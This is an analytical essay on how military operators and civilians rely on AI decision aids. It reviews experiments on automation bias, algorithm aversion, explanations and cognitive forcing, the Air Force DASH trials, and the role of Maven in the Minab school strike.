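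Each participant had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, going by the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they went through ten trials:

1. They saw an aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds, with some of its features partly or fully hidden.
2. They gave their own answer.
3. An adviser, which was either an AI or a human analyst, offered an identification.
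4. They kept their answer or switched.

The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a person, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and whether its advice was right. On average, participants received no advice in one trial in nine. The adviser never gave a reason, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether showing reasons helps.

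The main analysis uses the five easier trials, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easy trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easy trials in which that advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
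| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of easy trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The fourth row is the most useful because it counts only cases where there was an error to catch. Cadets switched to wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI.

These figures probably understate the problem because they include participants who began with the wrong answer. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice agreed with these participants and gave them no reason to switch. If practice scores roughly indicate how often people began with the right answer, cadets who began with it switched after wrong advice about 11% of the time (0.083 / 0.77), and members of the public did so about 35% of the time (0.182 / 0.52).

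Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching on AI, may explain the cadets' advantage, but they don't claim to have proved it. The two groups differed in many other ways. The public sample came from nine countries, took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and was 43% male, compared with 72% of the cadets. It also scored 52% in practice on a task where guessing would score 50%, so many of its members were close to guessing and had little to lose by switching answers. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a noisy measure of skill. Randomly assigning cadets to take a course before or after the experiment would test the effect of training more directly.

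The last row of the table may be weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than it looks, because its totals appear to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Kahn and colleagues conclude from the row that participants were much more likely to refuse good advice than to follow bad advice, and they describe counting only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy trials each, and AI advice in four-ninths of them, should have produced about 524 easy trials with AI advice. The cadets' percentages are based on 516, which is nearly all of them.

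About half of those 516 trials had correct advice. If all 229 refusals were real, cadets rejected more than four-fifths of the correct advice they received. More likely, in many of these cases the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it when the AI confirmed it. The true rate of disuse could be much lower than the figure in the table.

A more basic problem with calling these refusals aversion is that the AI was right about half the time, because the researchers randomised whether its advice was right. When there are only two answers to choose from, such advice provides no information, and anyone who knew the AI's record would do best to ignore it. Participants didn't know its record, so some may well have distrusted it for bad reasons, but they didn't distrust it more than its accuracy warranted.

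The cadets switched more often when the researchers told them the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they were told testing was unfinished (4.6%). They switched at nearly the same rate for AI advisers (6.5%) and human ones (6.1%). A summary table in the paper gives switching rates about twice as high overall, so the comparisons are safer to use than the levels. Kahn and colleagues interpret the effect of testing as a sign of justified confidence, since cadets gave more weight to an adviser with better credentials. That is sensible when the credentials are true, but in this experiment the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other one. The same habit would make cadets easier to mislead with a supplier's exaggerated test report, which is a reason to give operators test results that someone other than the supplier has checked.

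Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have protected all of them. Since every participant did this, the experiment can't show how much it helped. The Recommender's students, by contrast, saw its choice from the start. An operator reviewing a plan rarely has their own answer beforehand, because producing one would take the time that the AI planning system is supposed to save.

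### Australian cadets with labels on the screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in the role of a gunner with a remotely controlled weapon. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person approached or walked past a friendly soldier. The person might carry a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone. The cadets moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot, or let the clip run out. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, so the researchers could classify each decision as right or wrong under the rules of engagement and the law.

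Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and captions marking objects, some correctly and some incorrectly, imitating Athena AI, a system that detects and classifies objects in camera footage. The labels had no detectable effect on the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets trusted their own eyes enough to give the labels little weight. The result supports neither optimists nor pessimists about such systems, since both assume that soldiers will pay attention to the software's output.

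A study of this size could miss a moderate effect. The 81 cadets made 972 decisions. If a third of the clips had wrong labels and a third had none, the comparison would involve 324 decisions of each kind. Assuming that cadets were right about 80% of the time, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly plus or minus 6 percentage points, and somewhat more because each cadet made several decisions. Wrong labels could therefore have caused a few extra unlawful shots per hundred decisions without the researchers detecting it. Dobos and colleagues say it would be hasty to conclude that such tools will have no effect in battle.

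The gunner's position also made it unusually easy to do without the software, because a cadet could see everything a label described in the same picture. The operator in the resupply example can't see the bridge and must either trust the display or telephone someone. People may rely on an aid more when they can't look for themselves, but the experiment didn't test this. A label such as "rifle" is also a weaker prompt than a recommendation such as "engage", because it doesn't propose a decision.

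### Trust, approval and accuracy

These experiments measured different things, though people often discuss the results as if they were interchangeable. Questionnaires measure how much people say they trust AI, and approval rates measure how often they accept its proposals. Determining whether they accepted the right proposals requires a comparison with known answers.

In the West Point study, cadets and the public scored almost the same on the trust questionnaire (0.61 and 0.59), yet the public switched to wrong advice at more than twice the cadets' rate. In the statistical model, neither participants' trust in AI nor their AI background significantly predicted whether they would follow wrong advice.

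A single trust score can also hide opposite opinions. Cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to see many beneficial uses for it, but they were also more worried about its dangers. They tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people, while the public tended to agree. Someone who answers this way may have a realistic view of AI, but the average of their answers looks like mild enthusiasm.

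In October 2023, Paul Lushenko ran a survey experiment with senior officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges. He used a conjoint design, randomly varying the features of a hypothetical AI system to estimate how much each one affected the officers' trust. Their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. An earlier survey by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found that cadets trusted AI in theory but were conservative about its proper use and oversight.

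Surveys like these help a defence ministry predict which systems its officers will be willing to use. They are poor evidence of whether those officers will catch errors, because an officer can sincerely prefer strict human oversight and still miss an outdated bridge survey during a night shift.

Trust and approval can rise while accuracy falls, for example when a display gives a fluent but false account of the bridge. An army that chose between displays based on how satisfied its officers were might therefore buy the worse one.

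### How one force can show both bias and aversion

A force can suffer from both automation bias and algorithm aversion, because misuse means accepting wrong recommendations and disuse means rejecting right ones. Suppose an officer receives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and rejects 20 of the right ones but accepts 5 of the wrong ones. Approving only 75 recommendations could look like too much suspicion of the system, but the officer also accepted half of the wrong ones.

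The kind of decision also matters. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to rely on the system when many civilians might die. The same people might accept a proposed delivery schedule without checking it, in which case an experiment on schedules would show the opposite tendency. Stakes are probably not the whole explanation, since the West Point cadets treated human and AI advisers alike in a task that also involved telling friend from enemy, although they were classifying pictures rather than approving an attack.

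Over-reliance on AI may also vary within a force according to how much people know about AI. Kahn and colleagues took their public sample from a 2024 experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, which gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. Automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Over-reliance was greatest among people with some knowledge of AI and lower among those with the strongest background. A headquarters will contain people at every level of knowledge, and a short introductory course could conceivably move novices to the level where over-reliance is greatest. The expert group was small, which is a reason for caution, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered the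 survey's AI knowledge questions correctly.

A general warning to distrust the system would therefore help operators who rely on it too much but lead those who are already wary to reject more good plans. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that militaries may need different measures against too much trust and too little. A warning about a particular recommendation, such as one about the age of its main source, is less likely to have this side effect because it gives the operator no reason to reject other plans.

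Aversion doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes overall either, because an AI system can propose far more targets than people can. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 80% of the human list but only 40% of the AI's, and one approval in 20 was a mistake in both cases, they would make 4 mistaken approvals a year with the human process and 365 with the AI system. Shereshevsky's own concern is the number of lawful strikes, since armies have often attacked fewer targets than the law allows simply because they couldn't find them all.

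### Officers working on whole plans

Older trials of planning software come closer to what a headquarters does than experiments on a single choice, such as identifying an aircraft or approving a strike. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes a trial at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in which two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels worked through a brigade's planning process. One team used the traditional manual method, and the other had a set of decision aids that included CADET, a planning tool. The experimenters wanted to know whether such aids would make officers plan by the book, dull their intuition or make their plans more predictable to an enemy. They saw no evidence that the aids encouraged officers to plan by the book.

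Only one team used each method, so the experimenters could not separate the effect of the software from the abilities of the eight officers who had it. Another limitation is that their questions were about creativity, and a team can produce an imaginative plan without noticing that one of the software's assumptions is wrong.

*Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes a better-controlled comparison using war games of about two hours each. A commander fighting an urban battle received predictions of the enemy's actions either from software called RAID or from a staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts. The people playing the enemy did not know which source the commander had. This was a demanding comparison for RAID, because a commander below battalion level would not normally have a dedicated staff during such a fight. The researchers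 concluded that the predictions improved decisions.

The researchers compared both the accuracy of the predictions and the commander's success in the mission, which is more than most later studies of military AI have done. But mission success doesn't show how a commander handled the wrong predictions. A commander could win most games by accepting every prediction from a system that is usually right, and would then be unprepared when the enemy did something the system hadn't predicted. To measure this, the researchers would have needed to go through each game, mark the false predictions, and count how many of them the commander had acted on.

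## Experiments on AI explanations in civilian work

Civilian researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people take advice from an AI on questions with known answers. Doctors, students and paid online workers have judged hotel reviews, loan applications and possible frauds. Few of these tasks resemble military planning, but the civilian experiments far outnumber the defence ones and cover a wider range of explanations.

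### People, AI, and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision. To compare such different tasks, they used a measure called Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

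*g* = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of individual scores.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). On a test where individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the second difference would be 2.3 points.

The average conceals a clear pattern, which shows up in a single experiment that they describe. Participants did several tasks with the same screen design and an equally accurate AI:

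| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who were worse than the AI lowered its performance, while people who were better than the AI performed better with its help. The pooled results show the same split (*g* = −0.54 and 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an officer who knows the roads should benefit more from a route planner than one who has just arrived.

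Neither explanations nor confidence figures significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. This is a loose test because it mostly compares results across different experiments. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) provides a tighter test by including only experiments with a control group. Across 7,706 participants, adding an explanation to AI advice raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, or about one point on the same imaginary test. Advice with an explanation raised accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no advice, so most of the benefit came from the advice itself.

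Even 0.09 may overstate the gain. It was 0.05 in the studies with a low risk of bias, which could be due to chance, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The gain did not differ significantly between explanations that listed the most important inputs, those that showed similar cases, and those that described what would have changed the answer.

The latest pooled analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone.

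That link does not show that explanations helped anyone catch an error. People's scores would also rise if a persuasive paragraph led them to accept everything from an AI that was better at the task than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues also call the finding exploratory, since they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Their own checks covered only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

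### Explanations that make people agree

An average effect near zero can come from two large effects that cancel out. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked for this in studies with 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that workers would gain little by copying it. On the reviews, the AI scored 84%, and the larger bonuses started above 90%.

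All the workers who had help from an AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which either highlighted the key words in a review or gave a short written argument for an answer to a logic question.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, because the explanations made them more likely to agree with it in both cases.

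On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help and learned to rely on it less.

This result is worse than in the Recommender experiments, where fuller displays barely changed how often participants rejected wrong plans. The kind of explanation may account for the difference. A student could compare the Recommender's chart with a map and see that the rain was missing. Highlighted words show which parts of a review influenced the AI, but the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the writer liked the beer.

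### When checking is cheaper than starting again

Fok and Weld (2023) generalize from this difference in *In Search of Verifiability*. They claim that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer, so the person must either trust it or redo the work.

Some problems are slow to solve but quick to check. Suppose a signals officer has to give each of 30 units one of three radio frequencies so that no two neighbours share one. Finding such an assignment may take a very long search. Checking a finished one only means looking at each pair of neighbours once. (Mathematicians know this as colouring a graph with three colours, which is one of Fok and Weld's own examples.)

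Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from published studies by whether the explanation let a person check the AI's answer. In all five where it did, the person and the AI together beat either alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but the explanation was not clearly the reason, because people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence also beat both. The count is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were public, and someone less attached to their theory might have classified a few studies differently.

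*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports the best direct test, five studies in which 731 online participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

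The highlighted path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong exits in small mazes, and no clear difference in medium ones. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the suggestion.

The form of the explanation also mattered. Another group got the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", and accepted wrong exits about as often as people who had no explanation. In contrast, 15 participants saw a path that turned blue once it had gone through a wall, and none accepted a wrong exit. They faced only about 45 wrong suggestions between them, so the true rate of accepting them could still be several per cent.

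Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results as a choice between costs, much as Gegoff and colleagues explained why people stop checking a reliable aid. Take an operator who counts only time. A wrong route costs 6 hours and the planner is wrong one time in ten, so accepting without a check costs 36 minutes on average. The operator's options then depend on how long a check would take:

- Planning the route again takes an hour, so without an explanation the operator accepts.
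- A marked map brings the check down to 10 minutes, so the operator checks.
- Three pages of prose bring it down only to 50 minutes, so the operator still accepts.

If replanning the route took only 5 minutes, the operator would do it anyway and the map would add little, as in the small mazes. The account also predicts that people check more when more is at stake. Participants in the mazes did accept fewer wrong exits when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. But the Recommender's students did not ask for significantly more information on high-risk missions, so the effect of stakes is less certain than the effect of effort.

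Two features of the maze task limit what its results can show about plans. The first is that every mistake was visible on the screen. If a planning system's map still shows a bridge that has collapsed, the system will draw a route across it that is valid on the map, and an operator who follows the highlighted route will see no error. Highlighting makes it easy to check the route against the map, but the map itself needs a separate check.

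The other is that a maze has one right exit, whereas a plan can be workable and still be a poor choice. An operator can add up the hours on the northern route and confirm that the trucks will arrive in time, but this doesn't show whether a better route exists. To judge that, the operator needs to see the alternatives and what each would require, which a search planner can compute on request.

Fok and Weld call the faithfulness of an explanation largely irrelevant to such decisions. That holds only for claims the user can check. Much of a plan consists of forecasts, such as the chance of an ambush, that nobody can check before the trucks leave.

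### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means any step that slows people down before they accept an AI's advice, such as asking for their own answer first or making them wait for the advice. The West Point experiment could not measure the effect of answering first because all the cadets did so. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) could measure the effect of forcing because only some of their participants faced a forcing step. They found that it significantly reduced the acceptance of wrong advice, compared with simply showing explanations.

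Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing also made people accept less of the advice that was right, and that participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In an invented example, a planner makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. Forcing leads operators to reject 20 more of the wrong ones, which saves 6 hours each, and 45 more of the right ones, which wastes 3 hours each. The battalion saves 120 hours but loses 135. If the recommendations were for air strikes, rejecting 45 lawful targets might be well justified to avoid striking 20 wrong ones.

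Low satisfaction is also a practical problem, because an officer who dislikes a forced step will look for a way around it. For example, someone who must type an estimate before seeing the planner's answer can type "50%" every time.

Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thought. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in a setting closer to military work, the assessment of the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Among its 373 participants, three forcing methods did not reduce the bias that came from AI recommendations. The methods failed particularly with participants who had a low need for cognition, and an army can't assume that everyone on duty has a high one.

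### Reasons, doubts and sources from language models

Most of these experiments used AI that explains its output by highlighting words or ranking inputs, whereas a language model usually writes paragraphs of explanation without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began with a small study of people answering factual questions with ChatGPT. In 9 of the 13 cases where ChatGPT was wrong, the participant's final answer agreed with it. Participants who agreed with a wrong answer were slightly more confident on average (6.15) than those who disagreed with one (5.61). Participants said ChatGPT's explanations were important for judging whether its answers were reliable.

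Thirteen cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the researchers did not intend the study to produce one. The study does give some insight into what made people doubt. Some became less confident when a link was broken or a source looked disreputable, and some when ChatGPT changed its answer. But doubt rarely led to a different decision. Participants changed their answers between the two parts of the study in only 3 of 47 cases.

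Broken links were one of the cues that made people suspicious. Better software has largely removed that cue, since nearly every link from a leading model now opens, but the linked page still does not always support the claim.

The maze results suggest that a paragraph takes a lot of effort to check, and how much depends on what is wrong with it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that is incomplete, inconsistent, or invented. In the resupply example, an inconsistent paragraph might call the bridge survey nine days old in one line and "current" in another, and a careful reader could catch this from the text alone. An invented inspection would take longer to expose, because the reader would have to open the source. If the paragraph leaves out the rain upstream, nothing on the screen shows the omission, so the reader has to know about the rain already or think to ask.

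Longer explanations can work better than shorter ones. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and fewer still when they saw the complete solution. A complete solution lets readers test every step, so if the steps are easy to test, the result fits the account that people check more when checking takes less effort. *AI Watchdog* also cites work on data analysis in which people became better at verifying and steering an AI's output when the software split the task into subgoals and assumptions that they could edit. A plan can be split up the same way, since an assumption such as "Bridge open: yes" is easier to question on its own line than in the middle of a paragraph about the northern route.

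An AI system can also show uncertainty by giving arguments for more than one answer. Bansal and colleagues tried this before language models could do it well. Their system showed workers the argument for its top answer, and added the argument for its second choice when its confidence fell below a set level. Workers then agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as the researchers had hoped, but their final accuracy did not improve.

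The AI judged 50 beer reviews and made 8 mistakes. For 25 of the reviews, the display also gave an argument against the AI's answer. Seven of the mistakes were among these 25, but the other 18 answers were right, so a worker who became suspicious still had to work out which were which. The AI made the eighth mistake with high confidence, and the display gave only the argument in its favour. On the logic questions, where a person had written the arguments, 63% of the workers with this display found the AI's help useful, against 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was no more accurate.

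The study closest to military planning is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tested cognitive forcing on a language model's plans. In it, 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that first proposed a plan for the text, and some of them had to respond to a prompt as they reviewed the plan. A prompt about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not add to mental workload. Participants found a prompt based on "what if" questions more helpful.

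Planning an essay is very different from moving fuel under fire, where a plan can fail because the enemy has learned of it. But the result is encouraging because the prompt was easy to add and directed people to the part of a plan that they can often judge without repeating the search. A resupply display could show the question "What has to be true of the bridge for this route to work?" before the approve button becomes active. The result is also another case in which people preferred a design that served them less well.

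### What carries over to a headquarters

People's reluctance to check AI output should carry over to military decisions, and time pressure will probably make it stronger. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that when a task demands more time or attention than people have, they may fall back on the model's output without verifying it. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, a ten-minute check is harder to justify when three other decisions are waiting. Time pressure also makes forcing less practical. A single reviewer handling a thousand targets a day would have about 86 seconds for each, and a compulsory 30-second wait would take up more than a third of that time.

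It's less clear whether professionals or the online workers who took part in many of the experiments would suffer more from this. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. *AutoAnalysis* found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants, which would mean the civilian results slightly understate the benefit to trained staff.

Feedback is a bigger difference. Bansal and colleagues told workers after every answer whether they had been right. The workers could learn how often the AI failed and on what, yet explanations still led them to follow its mistakes on two of the three tasks. An operator who learns the outcome weeks later, or never, has less protection. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which starts from the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis, focuses on learning. A headquarters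 could provide some of this feedback by running exercises with planted errors and telling operators afterwards which ones they had missed.

Participants in the maze studies got feedback only in training, but the highlighted path still helped them in the large mazes of the main test. They didn't need to know the AI's record, because they could see whether the path went through a wall. Explanations that let people check an answer should therefore depend less on feedback than explanations that only help people decide how far to trust the system.

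Officers and online workers also have different motives for relying on AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that people can overrely on AI to avoid responsibility for a decision. An online worker who accepts a wrong answer loses a few cents and gains nothing by blaming the AI. An officer may find it safer to follow the system than to overrule it, even when its explanation gives grounds for doubt. Higher stakes would then lead to less checking, the opposite of what happened in the mazes.

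*AutoAnalysis* found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of a task than when both worked on the whole task. This is one of the more promising civilian findings, but it too is exploratory, and the 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. In the resupply problem, the planner would search the roads and the operator would find out whether the bridge is open, by telephone if necessary.

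The civilian evidence is weakest on deception. The wrong answers in these experiments came from the AI's ordinary failures or from researchers who planted them where participants could find them. An enemy will try to cause errors that pass whatever check the operator is likely to make. Fok and Weld count a quotation from a document as a way to verify an answer only if the source is trustworthy. A forged road report is not a trustworthy source, and displaying its exact words beside the claim makes the forgery more convincing. The operator needs information that the enemy had no chance to tamper with, such as a new report from someone who has gone to look at the bridge.

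## Exercises, combat use and accidents

Armed forces already use AI planning systems in exercises and in war, where the time pressure is real and errors arise naturally rather than being planted by experimenters. But the armed forces control most of the data, so most public evidence comes from official announcements, press investigations and anonymous officials.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force compared people with software in a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the second trial took place in Las Vegas in August, under the Air Force's team for modernising battle management. The service's human-performance researchers also took part. According to MeriTalk, teams first watched operations without machine help, then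 designed and tested tools to help the decision-makers.

The task in DASH 2 was to choose the best available weapon system for each target. Software made recommendations in under 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. BABL AI's *Air Force Experiment Shows AI Can Boost Speed and Accuracy* reports that two vendors produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy comparable to people's. In one case, the Department of War projected that a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

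If 70% of the 6,000 solutions had been valid, 1,800 would have been wrong. An operator who spent 10 seconds on each solution would need nearly 17 hours to review one hour's output. The software would therefore have to pick a few options to show, and its ranking would largely determine the decision before the operator saw any of them.

A later trial, DASH 3, covered whole courses of action. The US Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives these initial results:

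| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Share that were viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best system |

The second row compares the best software with people in general, so it overstates the typical gap. The timings are also inconsistent. The Air Force says the software was "up to 90% faster", which would cut 19 minutes to about two, but a time of under a minute would be a cut of about 95%. The figures come from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that led DASH 2, and he has an interest in the programme's success. He also said his team observed no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. Observers could easily miss a subtle error, such as giving a tanker aircraft slightly too little fuel.

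A 48% rate of valid drafts is surprisingly low for people who do this work, though the problems may have been hard or the standard strict. A staff would normally discard some of its drafts before a commander chose one. If each of three drafts independently has a 48% chance of being valid, there is an 86% chance that at least one is, but this helps only if somebody can tell which drafts are valid.

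The DASH figures are good evidence that software can draft plausible options quickly, but they provide little evidence about whether bad options are caught. The Air Force does not appear to have published a correct rejection rate. Its software took account of risk, fuel and time limits, but the operator does not necessarily see the risks it calculates. After DASH 2, Ohlund said he looked forward to having machines "help illuminate risk" and possible gains and losses, which would be level 3 information in the SAT model.

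### Maven and the newer targeting agent

The Pentagon's main system for this work in combat is Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. In a video that Lyngaas describes, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer showed how Maven identifies possible targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Staff previously moved targets by hand between eight or nine systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the fullest public account of Maven's use against Iran, reports that the system combines more than 150 data inputs. Lyngaas's sources say that Anthropic's Claude also sifted data to flag potential targets in the war with Iran.

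These accounts describe what data the system takes in and how quickly it produces targets. Much less is public about what a reviewer sees beside a proposed target, such as a reason, a confidence figure or the date of the latest image. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) reviewed military AI in three cases, including Maven, in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. They also found it hard to determine which technologies a system contained, and harder still to identify its role in a particular decision without privileged access.

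In June 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported on a tool built from AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. It also noted continuing concerns about the agents' power and governance. There appears to be no public test of whether commanders can tell the tool's good options from its bad ones. The civilian research agents that Hirsch and colleagues studied introduced errors as they summarised one another's work, so a commander would want to see the original source behind a target, not only an agent's account of it.

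### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. Lyngaas cites Iranian state media for at least 168 children, which may be the same total with the adults counted as children. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, has cited at least 156 dead. His breakdown, published in the Iranian Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, includes at least 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents who had come to fetch their children, and a teacher's unborn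 child.

The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but has not released its report. Officials involved in the investigation spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, and the Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's article in September. Some facts about the strike have independent support, while others depend on what those officials said.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Weapons analysts identified Tomahawk fragments, and Iran has no Tomahawks |
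| The school had been separate from the neighbouring naval base for years | Satellite images show a dividing wall by 2016 and later a soccer pitch and play markings |
| An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the targeting database | Bloomberg's reporting |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven | Anonymous officials involved in the investigation |
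| What Maven displayed about the site | Not public |
| Whether software or a person first proposed the site for the first day's strikes | Not public |

The fragments matter because the Trump administration first blamed Iran, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The United States has still not publicly accepted responsibility.

The officials describe several compounding failures. The database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven with other potential targets. The site then became a recommended target for the first day. Planners were in a hurry because the administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and the attack hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. No specialist in preventing civilian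 harm reviewed the site. Cuts had reduced the number of these specialists at U.S. Central Command, which carried out the strike, from ten to one. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly cautions that the reporting does not show that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. Outdated records have also caused such disasters without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on maps and databases that did not show the embassy's current address.

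If the officials' account is right, a written explanation from the software would probably have repeated the error. An explanation such as "Revolutionary Guard naval facility, according to the main intelligence database" would have been easy to read and faithful to the system's data, but wrong. A source line giving the date when somebody last examined images of the site might have helped. It could not have shown the analyst's 2019 remarks, because they were in a system that was not connected to the database.

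### When no warning appears

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. Palantir told reporters that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence pointed to its software as the cause. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

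A mistaken belief about what software checks can be dangerous even if everything on the screen is accurate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 target entries are out of date, and staff believe the software would flag 8 of them. When no flags appear, they would expect about 2 outdated entries. If the software has no such check, all 10 remain, and the staff have underestimated the risk by a factor of five because they misread the absence of flags. These figures are invented, but the officials' account describes the same misunderstanding.

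A display could prevent this by listing the checks that nobody has made, for example "Current use of building: not checked since 2015". After the strike, Palantir instead added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. According to a person familiar with the work, the tools have already caught some anomalies. But unless staff know how many errors the tools miss, they can't tell how much to trust a target with no flags, so the tools could recreate the old problem in a milder form.

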